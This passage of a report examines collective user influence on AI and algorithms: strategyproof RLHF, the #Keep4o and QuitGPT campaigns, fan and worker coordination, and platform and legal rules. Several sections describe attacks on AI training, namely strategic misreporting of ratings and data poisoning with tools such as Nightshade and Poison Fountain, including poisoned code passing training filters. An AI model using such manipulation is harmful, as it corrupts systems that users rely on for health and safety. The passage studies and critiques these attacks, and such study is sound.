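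### Can a company make dishonest ratings pointless?

A company could try to learn from ratings in a way that gives people no reason to exaggerate. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a method strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. They prove that two existing methods for combining people's preferences are not strategyproof. For one of them, they construct a case in which a single rater makes the trained model almost worthless to the raters as a whole by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

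A method is strategyproof if raters cannot gain by misreporting their preferences. With k raters, any such method will in the worst case provide only 1/k of the average benefit that the best model could provide. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two options. If it follows one rater out of ten and the other nine want something different, most of the possible benefit is lost.

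Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this by making further assumptions about which behaviours the model can learn. They estimate each rater's preferences separately and take the median for each feature. Suppose five people want a chatbot's formality to be 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a scale of ten. The average and the median are both 4. If the last person claims to want 10, the average rises to 4.8 but the median stays at 4. In the full method, a rater can still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as each rater supplies more data.

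A median limits the effect of exaggerated ratings, but a collective would still keep its influence if it recruited many sincere raters. If two more people join who honestly want a formality of 9, for example, the median rises to 5. The theory also assumes that the company knows who each rater is and chooses what they compare, which suits paid raters better than chatbot users who rate responses whenever they like.

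### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users have also put pressure on OpenAI openly. When the company made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o for most users. Many of them demanded it back under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and 13% described how people depended on it, mostly for work. Paying customers also objected to losing the choice between models.

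Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option, very probably because of the campaign. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive acknowledged the feedback at the time, and that OpenAI later said some users had needed longer to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

Nobody knows how many people took part. The posts in Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts. Wu collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026, but a few devoted users could have written many of them. The people who posted publicly were probably a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, yet they got a model back for everyone who missed it and had access to the option.

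The campaign's success lasted roughly six months. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had selected. On 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite continued protest.

OpenAI had a reason to resist bringing GPT-4o back permanently. It had said that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o partly by reducing unhealthy emotional reliance, while many campaigners valued GPT-4o because they felt close to it. Keeping both models available could satisfy people with opposite tastes for a while, but a single reward signal can't, because it combines the ratings of people who want warmth with those of people who find it cloying.

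### The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT

In early 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to delete ChatGPT and boycott OpenAI. Its complaints were about politics, not the chatbot's answers. The allied campaign Resist and Unsubscribe accused OpenAI of being President Trump's biggest donor in the technology industry and of helping ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Cancelling one subscription is narrow and easy, and Resist and Unsubscribe repeated QuitGPT's argument that the most effective boycotts in history were too.

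The boycott grew at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. The contract was worth up to $200 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. Estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower, published by Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, show the reaction in the United States:

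| ChatGPT in the United States | Change |
|---|---|
| Uninstalls on 28 February | up 295% in a day |
| One-star reviews on 28 February | up 775% in a day |
| Daily users on 28 February | down 13% in a day |
| Daily users after the weekend's losses | down 2% on the previous week |

Uninstalls could nearly quadruple with little change in the number of users, because few people delete an app on an ordinary day. If one user in 1,000 normally does, a 295% increase would raise that to about four. Part of the 13% fall may be because people use ChatGPT less on Saturdays. The figures don't show how many people cancelled a subscription, and someone who deletes the app can still use the website.

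Anthropic gained more than OpenAI lost, at least in relative terms. Its chatbot Claude rose from 124th in Apple's US app store in late January to first, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Its revenue from in-app subscriptions rose 28% on 27 February and another 25% the next day. Still, ChatGPT had about 60 times as many mobile users. Some new users may have tried Claude because the news made them curious rather than because they were angry with OpenAI.

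OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but the company still had the contract that people were protesting against. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reports that QuitGPT was still urging people to leave in June, when OpenAI was considering a stock market listing.

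A boycott has to stand out from a large number of ordinary cancellations. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) reports on a study of card payments by 174 million US consumers, in which four major providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, kept only 20% to 45% of their subscribers for a year. If people leave at a steady rate, these providers lose 6% to 13% of their subscribers each month. A company with a million subscribers would lose at least 60,000 in an ordinary month, so it might not notice 5,000 more who left in protest unless they said why.

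The same figures show that leaving is easy. Consumers increasingly regard the leading chatbots as close substitutes, and many switch when a new model comes out. This makes a threat to leave more credible, but it also means protesters may come back for the next model.

### Ratings compared with complaints and cancellations

Ratings have probably changed more people's conversations than any campaign has, because the update that made ChatGPT more flattering went to its users in general. But for groups that want a particular result, complaints have worked better. #Keep4o campaigners got what they asked for within days, while there is no well-documented case of a group deliberately changing a commercial chatbot through coordinated ratings.

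Users can explain what they want in a complaint. A thumbs-down shows the company that something was wrong with an answer, but users can't use it to ask the company to bring back an old model or give up a contract. A company can also respond to a complaint straight away, whereas a rating has no effect on the model until the company trains on it.

Complaints work best when the company can meet the demand without losing much. To keep GPT-4o available, OpenAI only had to continue running a model it already had, but leaving the Pentagon deal would have meant giving up a large customer. The demands behind the two Reddit blackouts also differed in how much Reddit would have lost by meeting them.

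The effect of users leaving is less certain. It moved downloads and revenue to a competitor, which complaints alone don't do, but OpenAI's number of users barely fell. Losing the data of those who left probably mattered even less, since millions of other people kept supplying conversations. Leaving may have helped more by making complaints credible, and some #Keep4o posts came from people who were considering a move to Google's Gemini.

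Ratings might be more useful for problems too narrow to attract public attention, such as a chatbot's repeated mistakes about a rare disease. Few other people would rate those answers, and the company would have no reason to prefer the mistakes. Patients could ask the same questions before and after each update to see whether the answers improved. They still couldn't tell whether their ratings had caused any improvement unless the company disclosed how it had used them.

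## When coordinated action is legitimate and when it is manipulation

A developer can get the same kind of data from patients who rate a chatbot's answers about their disease as from people a company pays to praise its drug. The model learns from both in the same way, so the difference that makes the first acceptable and the second a fraud lies outside the data.

### The argument for legitimacy

The usual defence of collective action is that users produce the data a platform learns from, but the platform uses it for goals that differ from theirs and over which they have no formal say. When users coordinate, they only make choices that were already theirs, such as which song to play or which job to accept, so on this view they may do so to change how the system behaves.

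Producing data gives people a claim to limited control. A customer who writes a review can fairly decide what it says and whether to delete it. But the ranking also depends on thousands of other customers' reviews and on the company's engineering, so writing one review can't justify control over the whole ranking.

*Algorithms of Resistance* (Bonini and Treré, 2024) describes the difference in goals as a clash between two "moral economies", a term from the historian E. P. Thompson. Thompson argued that the crowds in the food riots of eighteenth-century England were driven not only by hunger but also by a belief that bread had a fair price, and they forced merchants to sell at that price even when the market price was higher. An Uber driver may likewise think that no fare should fall below a certain amount, however many drivers are available. Such beliefs explain why users feel entitled to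 interfere, but they don't show that the users are right. Thompson did not claim that the rioters were more moral than the supporters of free markets.

DeVrio and colleagues report that organisations rarely consult the people their algorithms harm, and that ordinary people who participate in AI rarely control the decisions. Yet few would call it an injustice that shoppers have no vote on how a supermarket arranges its shelves. The lack of a formal say matters more when people can't easily leave. A courier who depends on an app for income has a stronger complaint than a listener who can switch to another music service.

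The premise about choices is the weakest, because acts that are permissible individually can become wrong when people agree to do them together. Each shop may set its own prices, but shops that fix prices together gain a power over customers that none of them has alone. A collective forms to gain similar power over an algorithm. The choices also have to be the members' own. Xiao and colleagues found that rational arguments alone often fail to motivate ordinary fans, so organisers resort to guilt. Someone who streams a song out of guilt still chooses to do it, but the play count becomes a worse measure of what fans want.

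The argument therefore supports a presumption that people may try to influence a system that affects them and that they help to train. The presumption does not hold if their methods or the effects on others give a good reason against the attempt.

### Who bears the cost

Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, judge attempts to influence an algorithm by four values: the autonomy of the people it assesses, the accuracy of its decisions, the fairness with which it distributes benefits, and the effort everyone spends on moves and countermoves. They conclude that people who don't try to influence the algorithm subsidise those who do. If a secret mark moves one freelancer onto the first page of search results, it pushes off another, who may be better qualified and may never have heard of the campaign.

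The company's response can add to the harm. The company may make its algorithm harder to influence by relying more on facts people can't easily change, such as their postcode, income or occupation. More of the errors may then affect people from poor neighbourhoods, who may have had nothing to do with the campaign.

Defenders can reply that outsiders didn't agree to the existing ranking either, which gives a tenth of artists four fifths of all recommendations. Bambauer and Zarsky also compare some of this behaviour to gleaning, the biblical right of the poor to gather what farmers drop in their fields. A perfectly rigid system would deprive weaker people of benefits that take almost nothing from others. But a group that relies on this reply has to show that its campaign makes the distribution fairer, and fans are poor judges of how much attention their favourite singer deserves.

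Another objection is that organised groups can outweigh much larger unorganised ones. In an election, 1% of voters have only 1% of the votes, but in a ranking system, 1% of users with a rare signal can determine how the model treats it, and the other 99% may not know there was anything to decide. Influence is also unequal within a group because, as Karan and colleagues note, a user's history with the system can greatly change their effect on it. Campaigns also take time and knowledge, so the best-organised group is often not the worst-off. The objection is weaker when few people have a stake in the outcome. If a hundred patients get a chatbot to give better answers about a rare disease, people who never ask about it lose nothing.

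Harassers, propagandists and fraudsters can use the same methods as fans and activists. Bonini and Treré accept that their idea of competing moral values also covers click fraud and political bots. They therefore distinguish attempts to influence algorithms from above, by a state or corporation, from attempts from below, by teenagers or a social movement. This distinction helps to identify abuses of power, but it does not separate legitimate action from harassment, because a crowd that gangs up on one person also acts from below. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that in the conflict over AI on Reddit, both sides used reporting, voting and copyright-detection tools against each other.

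### Testing the criteria on pairs of cases

A fan who plays a song from a thousand accounts misleads everyone who reads the chart as a measure of how many people like the song, while a thousand fans who each play it once do not. The false number of people makes this wrong, not the false names. A trans user who posts under a pseudonym to avoid harassment still contributes only one person's data. But a campaign can be illegitimate even if everyone in it uses a real identity, for example when a thousand people falsely report a post to get it removed.

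Residents who publish accurate stories about their neighbourhood use the same gap in search results as the Redditors who invented a president's death, but the hoax deceived some readers. When people will read and believe a statement, its truth nearly settles whether spreading it is legitimate. This test is harder to apply to clicks. The thriller readers in the earlier example misrepresented their taste by boosting the poetry book, yet the poetry lover then got the right recommendation. For signals like these, it makes more sense to ask whether the recommendations suit the people who receive them better or worse than before.

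Members of #DeclineNow tell every driver they can reach about their $7 rule, whereas freelancers who put a secret mark in their résumés would depend on other freelancers not knowing about it. Openness gives the people affected a chance to object, join in or organise against the plan. But it also helps the company work out what to filter out, and it can expose workers to penalties. It seems reasonable to expect a group to disclose what it is doing and why, but not who its members are. The freelancers couldn't do even that without losing their advantage.

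Fans who promote an unknown singer spread the loss over many other artists, as in the playlist study, while fans who push down a rival aim all of it at one person. Pushing something down can still be legitimate, as when readers of r/worldnews fact-checked articles from unreliable sites. Since most fans probably believe their favourite deserves more attention, a claim of neglect is more convincing if outsiders can check it. For example, in the Goodreads test, the model recommended one author's book to only 7% of the readers who had chosen it.

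When users leave a music service, the company loses revenue, but it has no right to their business. Feeding the service false listening histories, a form of data poisoning, also hurts the company, but Vincent and colleagues point out that poisoning generally does so through deception and by affecting what other users experience. How badly it affects those users depends on what they need the system for. A bad song recommendation wastes a few minutes of a listener's time, but a wrong answer about a medicine can injure someone.

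Inflating the number of participants and publishing falsehoods that others rely on come closest to making any campaign illegitimate. Secrecy, targeting a rival and damaging the company are matters of degree, and a good enough cause might outweigh them.

### Is one edit per playlist authentic?

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner give a precise definition of authentic action. If p is a member's original playlist and p′ is the altered one, a strategy is authentic if, for every playlist,

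Lev(p, p′) ≤ 1.

Lev is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into the other. Adding the promoted song takes one insertion, so it satisfies the rule. Anyone who has both versions of a playlist can check whether the change follows the rule. The rule also serves its purpose of keeping the playlists enjoyable for their owners.

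A limit of one edit per playlist is an inadequate test of legitimacy. Someone with 500 playlists can make 500 edits that all count as authentic. A record label could pay 1,000 strangers to add a song they have never heard, and every edit would pass. Ten successive campaigns that each add one song would also pass. Yet a listener who moves a favourite song from tenth place to second would fail, because the move takes a deletion and an insertion.

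The rule limits how much a playlist changes, regardless of who changes it or why. Limiting each person to one edit would address the owner of 500 playlists, and requiring people to disclose payment would address the record label. But to enforce both measures, the platform would have to know which accounts belong to the same person and who had been paid.

### Can poisoning be civil disobedience?

Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI* (2026), an article by researchers at Monash University, compares poisoning to Rosa Parks's refusal to sit at the back of a segregated bus and to hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls during labour disputes. The researchers argue that poisoning may be ethical civil disobedience if AI companies, with the state's approval, affect people's rights to privacy, copyright or safe work. Thomson, who studies visual communication, similarly defends it as a response to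 an intrusion on the moral rights of artists and users.

The Monash researchers cite the philosopher John Rawls, but his definition makes their case harder. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change the law or government policy. He expected people to accept the legal consequences and normally to try legal means first. Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, came much closer to this than most poisoners. According to *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026), she and two other activists organised a blockade of OpenAI's entrance. She refused to leave when the police broke it up, and became the first person to be sentenced to jail for protesting against AI. Poison Fountain announces its aim publicly, but participating websites hide its links.

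Secret poisoning might be right even if it isn't civil disobedience in Rawls's sense. The philosopher Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that covert lawbreaking can also be a principled response to injustice. Artists who apply Nightshade to their own pictures may not be breaking any law, which leaves them with less to justify. A company can avoid the damage by not training on their pictures.

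A more serious objection is that poisoning could harm people who rely on the system for health or safety. The researchers in Stuff acknowledge that users trust AI too much, so poisoning could contribute to the harms it is meant to resist. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction or the smell of gas has no part in the dispute and may not notice that the answer is wrong.

Some evidence suggests that poisoned material could get into training data. Zhang and colleagues found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the code samples they examined from Poison Foundation. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public set of filters for training code, compared with 95.0% of real code. They also found that the web archive Common Crawl contained output from poisoning tools and from crawler traps, which lead crawlers through endless generated pages. But they found only one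 such page, from a crawler trap, in FineWeb, a dataset prepared for training. These findings don't show that poisoning has harmed anyone who used a chatbot.

*Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), which reports an experiment on misleading AI research systems with poisoned datasets, advises against such poisoning under any circumstances. The researchers kept their own datasets off the public internet. In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) doubts that poisoning counts as resistance, because it achieves too little. Companies update their defences, and AI tools keep improving. Wilkowski argues that an effective attack would have to make AI useless for at least some of its most critical applications.

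These objections leave campaigners to choose between poisoning too weak to put much pressure on companies and stronger poisoning that would also hurt people who depend on the models. Artists can partly avoid this problem because nobody is endangered when a model generates a bad picture of a dog, but a campaign against general-purpose models can't choose which answers it damages.

There are also gentler methods. By July 2025, more than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to block AI crawlers. Zhang and colleagues identified anti-AI actions in Reddit communities devoted to the conflict over AI, and only 4.6% of those actions involved data poisoning. More than half targeted crawling or training data, mostly through tools that alter images to protect them from AI. These figures include actions people only discussed as well as those they reported taking, so they don't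 show how many people poisoned data.

### How platforms draw the line

Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, the policy for Facebook and Instagram, defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour as a sophisticated deception in which false identities are central and the operators try to evade detection or appear authentic. Real people who coordinate from their own accounts don't meet this definition. The policy also prohibits using inauthentic accounts to harass or silence others through the reporting system, which leaves false reports by real people to other rules. An earlier version explicitly prohibited using such accounts to mislead people about how popular something was, but the current text doesn't mention popularity.

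Facebook found that checking whether accounts were fake was too narrow a test. The Nation Thailand's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021) describes a rule for groups that spread misinformation, hate and "social harm" without breaking the rules on inauthentic content. The company immediately used it to shut down large parts of a German network that promoted the Querdenken conspiracy theory about covid-19. Such a rule can cover harassment by real people, but "social harm" is much harder to define than a fake account, which gives the company more discretion over which movements to allow.

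Spotify's *Artificial Streaming* defines an artificial stream as one that doesn't reflect "genuine user listening intent". Such streams earn no royalties, don't count towards charts and don't improve a song's recommendations. Spotify has a good argument that counting them would harm artists who aren't involved. For example, if artists share a fixed pool of royalties in proportion to their streams, and 10 million of 250 million streams are artificial, counting those streams would reduce the other artists' combined income by 4%.

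Intention is hard to observe, though. A fan who plays a song 50 times out of love produces the same streaming data as one who does it for the chart, and many fans have both motives. Bonini and Treré describe an artist who played their own music for long periods to earn royalties. The distributor removed a song because very few people had streamed it a huge number of times. That pattern is easy to detect, but a small group of devoted listeners could also produce it.

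Rutgers' *Platforms Can't Settle on Appropriate Engagement-Boosting Practices* summarises research by Petre, Duffy and Hund, who concluded that such rules seem to reflect the companies' power and commercial interests more than a coherent understanding of manipulation. A rule can serve a company's interests and still be fair, as the royalty example suggests. But the company has a conflict of interest when it decides a doubtful case.

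Calling a campaign "gaming" doesn't settle whether it is legitimate. Sax and Wang (2025), in *From threat to opportunity*, describe gaming as a strategic attempt to get a better outcome than the system's design intended. By that definition, users who correct a mistake in the design are also gaming the system. Companies also cite the risk of gaming to argue against having to explain their algorithms.

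### What the law adds

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. If they demote a post or suspend an account for breaking their rules, they generally have to give reasons, and the user can complain. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce serious risks, including those to elections, public health and freedom of expression. They have to consider how deliberate manipulation, such as inauthentic use or automation, contributes to those risks.

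The act doesn't prohibit users from coordinating, but it requires platforms to temporarily stop processing reports, after a warning, from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones. This could help against a few persistent harassers, but not against a crowd whose members each file one false report.

Laws on fake reviews mainly target businesses. EU law bars traders from submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews to promote products. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bars businesses from writing or selling reviews attributed to people who don't exist or never used the product. It also bars them from paying for reviews that express a particular opinion. Customers who agree to leave honest one-star ratings for a game they bought break neither rule, but a rival company that pays for the same ratings breaks the American rule and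 possibly the European one.

The legal status of poisoning is less clear. Individuals may face criminal penalties under American or British computer misuse laws, according to Stuff, and would probably breach AI companies' terms of service. The EU's AI Act requires developers to take appropriate measures against data poisoning. One provision of the main American computer misuse statute covers people who knowingly send information to a computer and thereby intentionally damage it without authorisation. It is uncertain whether this applies to someone who leaves faulty text on their own website, because the AI company's crawler fetches the text. The site's owner may also never have agreed to the company's terms.

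### Having a say in the rules

Formal participation could answer some of the objections to collective action, because it can include people who would never join a campaign. From 2009, Facebook let users vote on changes to its governing documents, but the result bound the company only if 30% of users took part. In December 2012, about 669,000 people voted on changes that included abolishing the votes, and 88% were against. A binding result required roughly 300 million voters, so Facebook went ahead with the changes.

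Smaller groups can consider a question more carefully. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to suggest principles for a chatbot and vote on them, then trained an experimental model on the result. Participants could put what they wanted into words, and the votes showed where people with different opinions agreed. But Anthropic chose the question and had no obligation to release the model.

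Couriers in the EU have a firmer right to participate. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives about introducing or substantially changing automated management systems, though the representatives cannot veto these decisions.

Collective action needs nobody's permission, and it can draw attention to a problem that managers have missed or prefer to ignore. But DeVrio and colleagues point out that people who act within a system usually have to accept its basic logic. Their gains can also be fragile. Users persuaded Twitter to drop its image-cropping tool, but after Elon Musk bought the company, he disbanded its AI ethics team. Participants with real decision-making power could change the system's goals, and they would have to defend their proposals to people who stand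 to lose. They could also help decide what counts as manipulation. Petre and her colleagues call for this in the research that Rutgers describes, and want a wider range of content creators to influence the rules and their enforcement.

Giving users a formal say would also change what they can justify doing on their own. If couriers had a real vote on how an app distributes orders, they could no longer defend a campaign by saying that nobody had asked them, and a secret effort to evade a rule most of them had approved would be hard to excuse. But if the company consulted them every year and always ignored the answer, their case would be nearly as strong as before.
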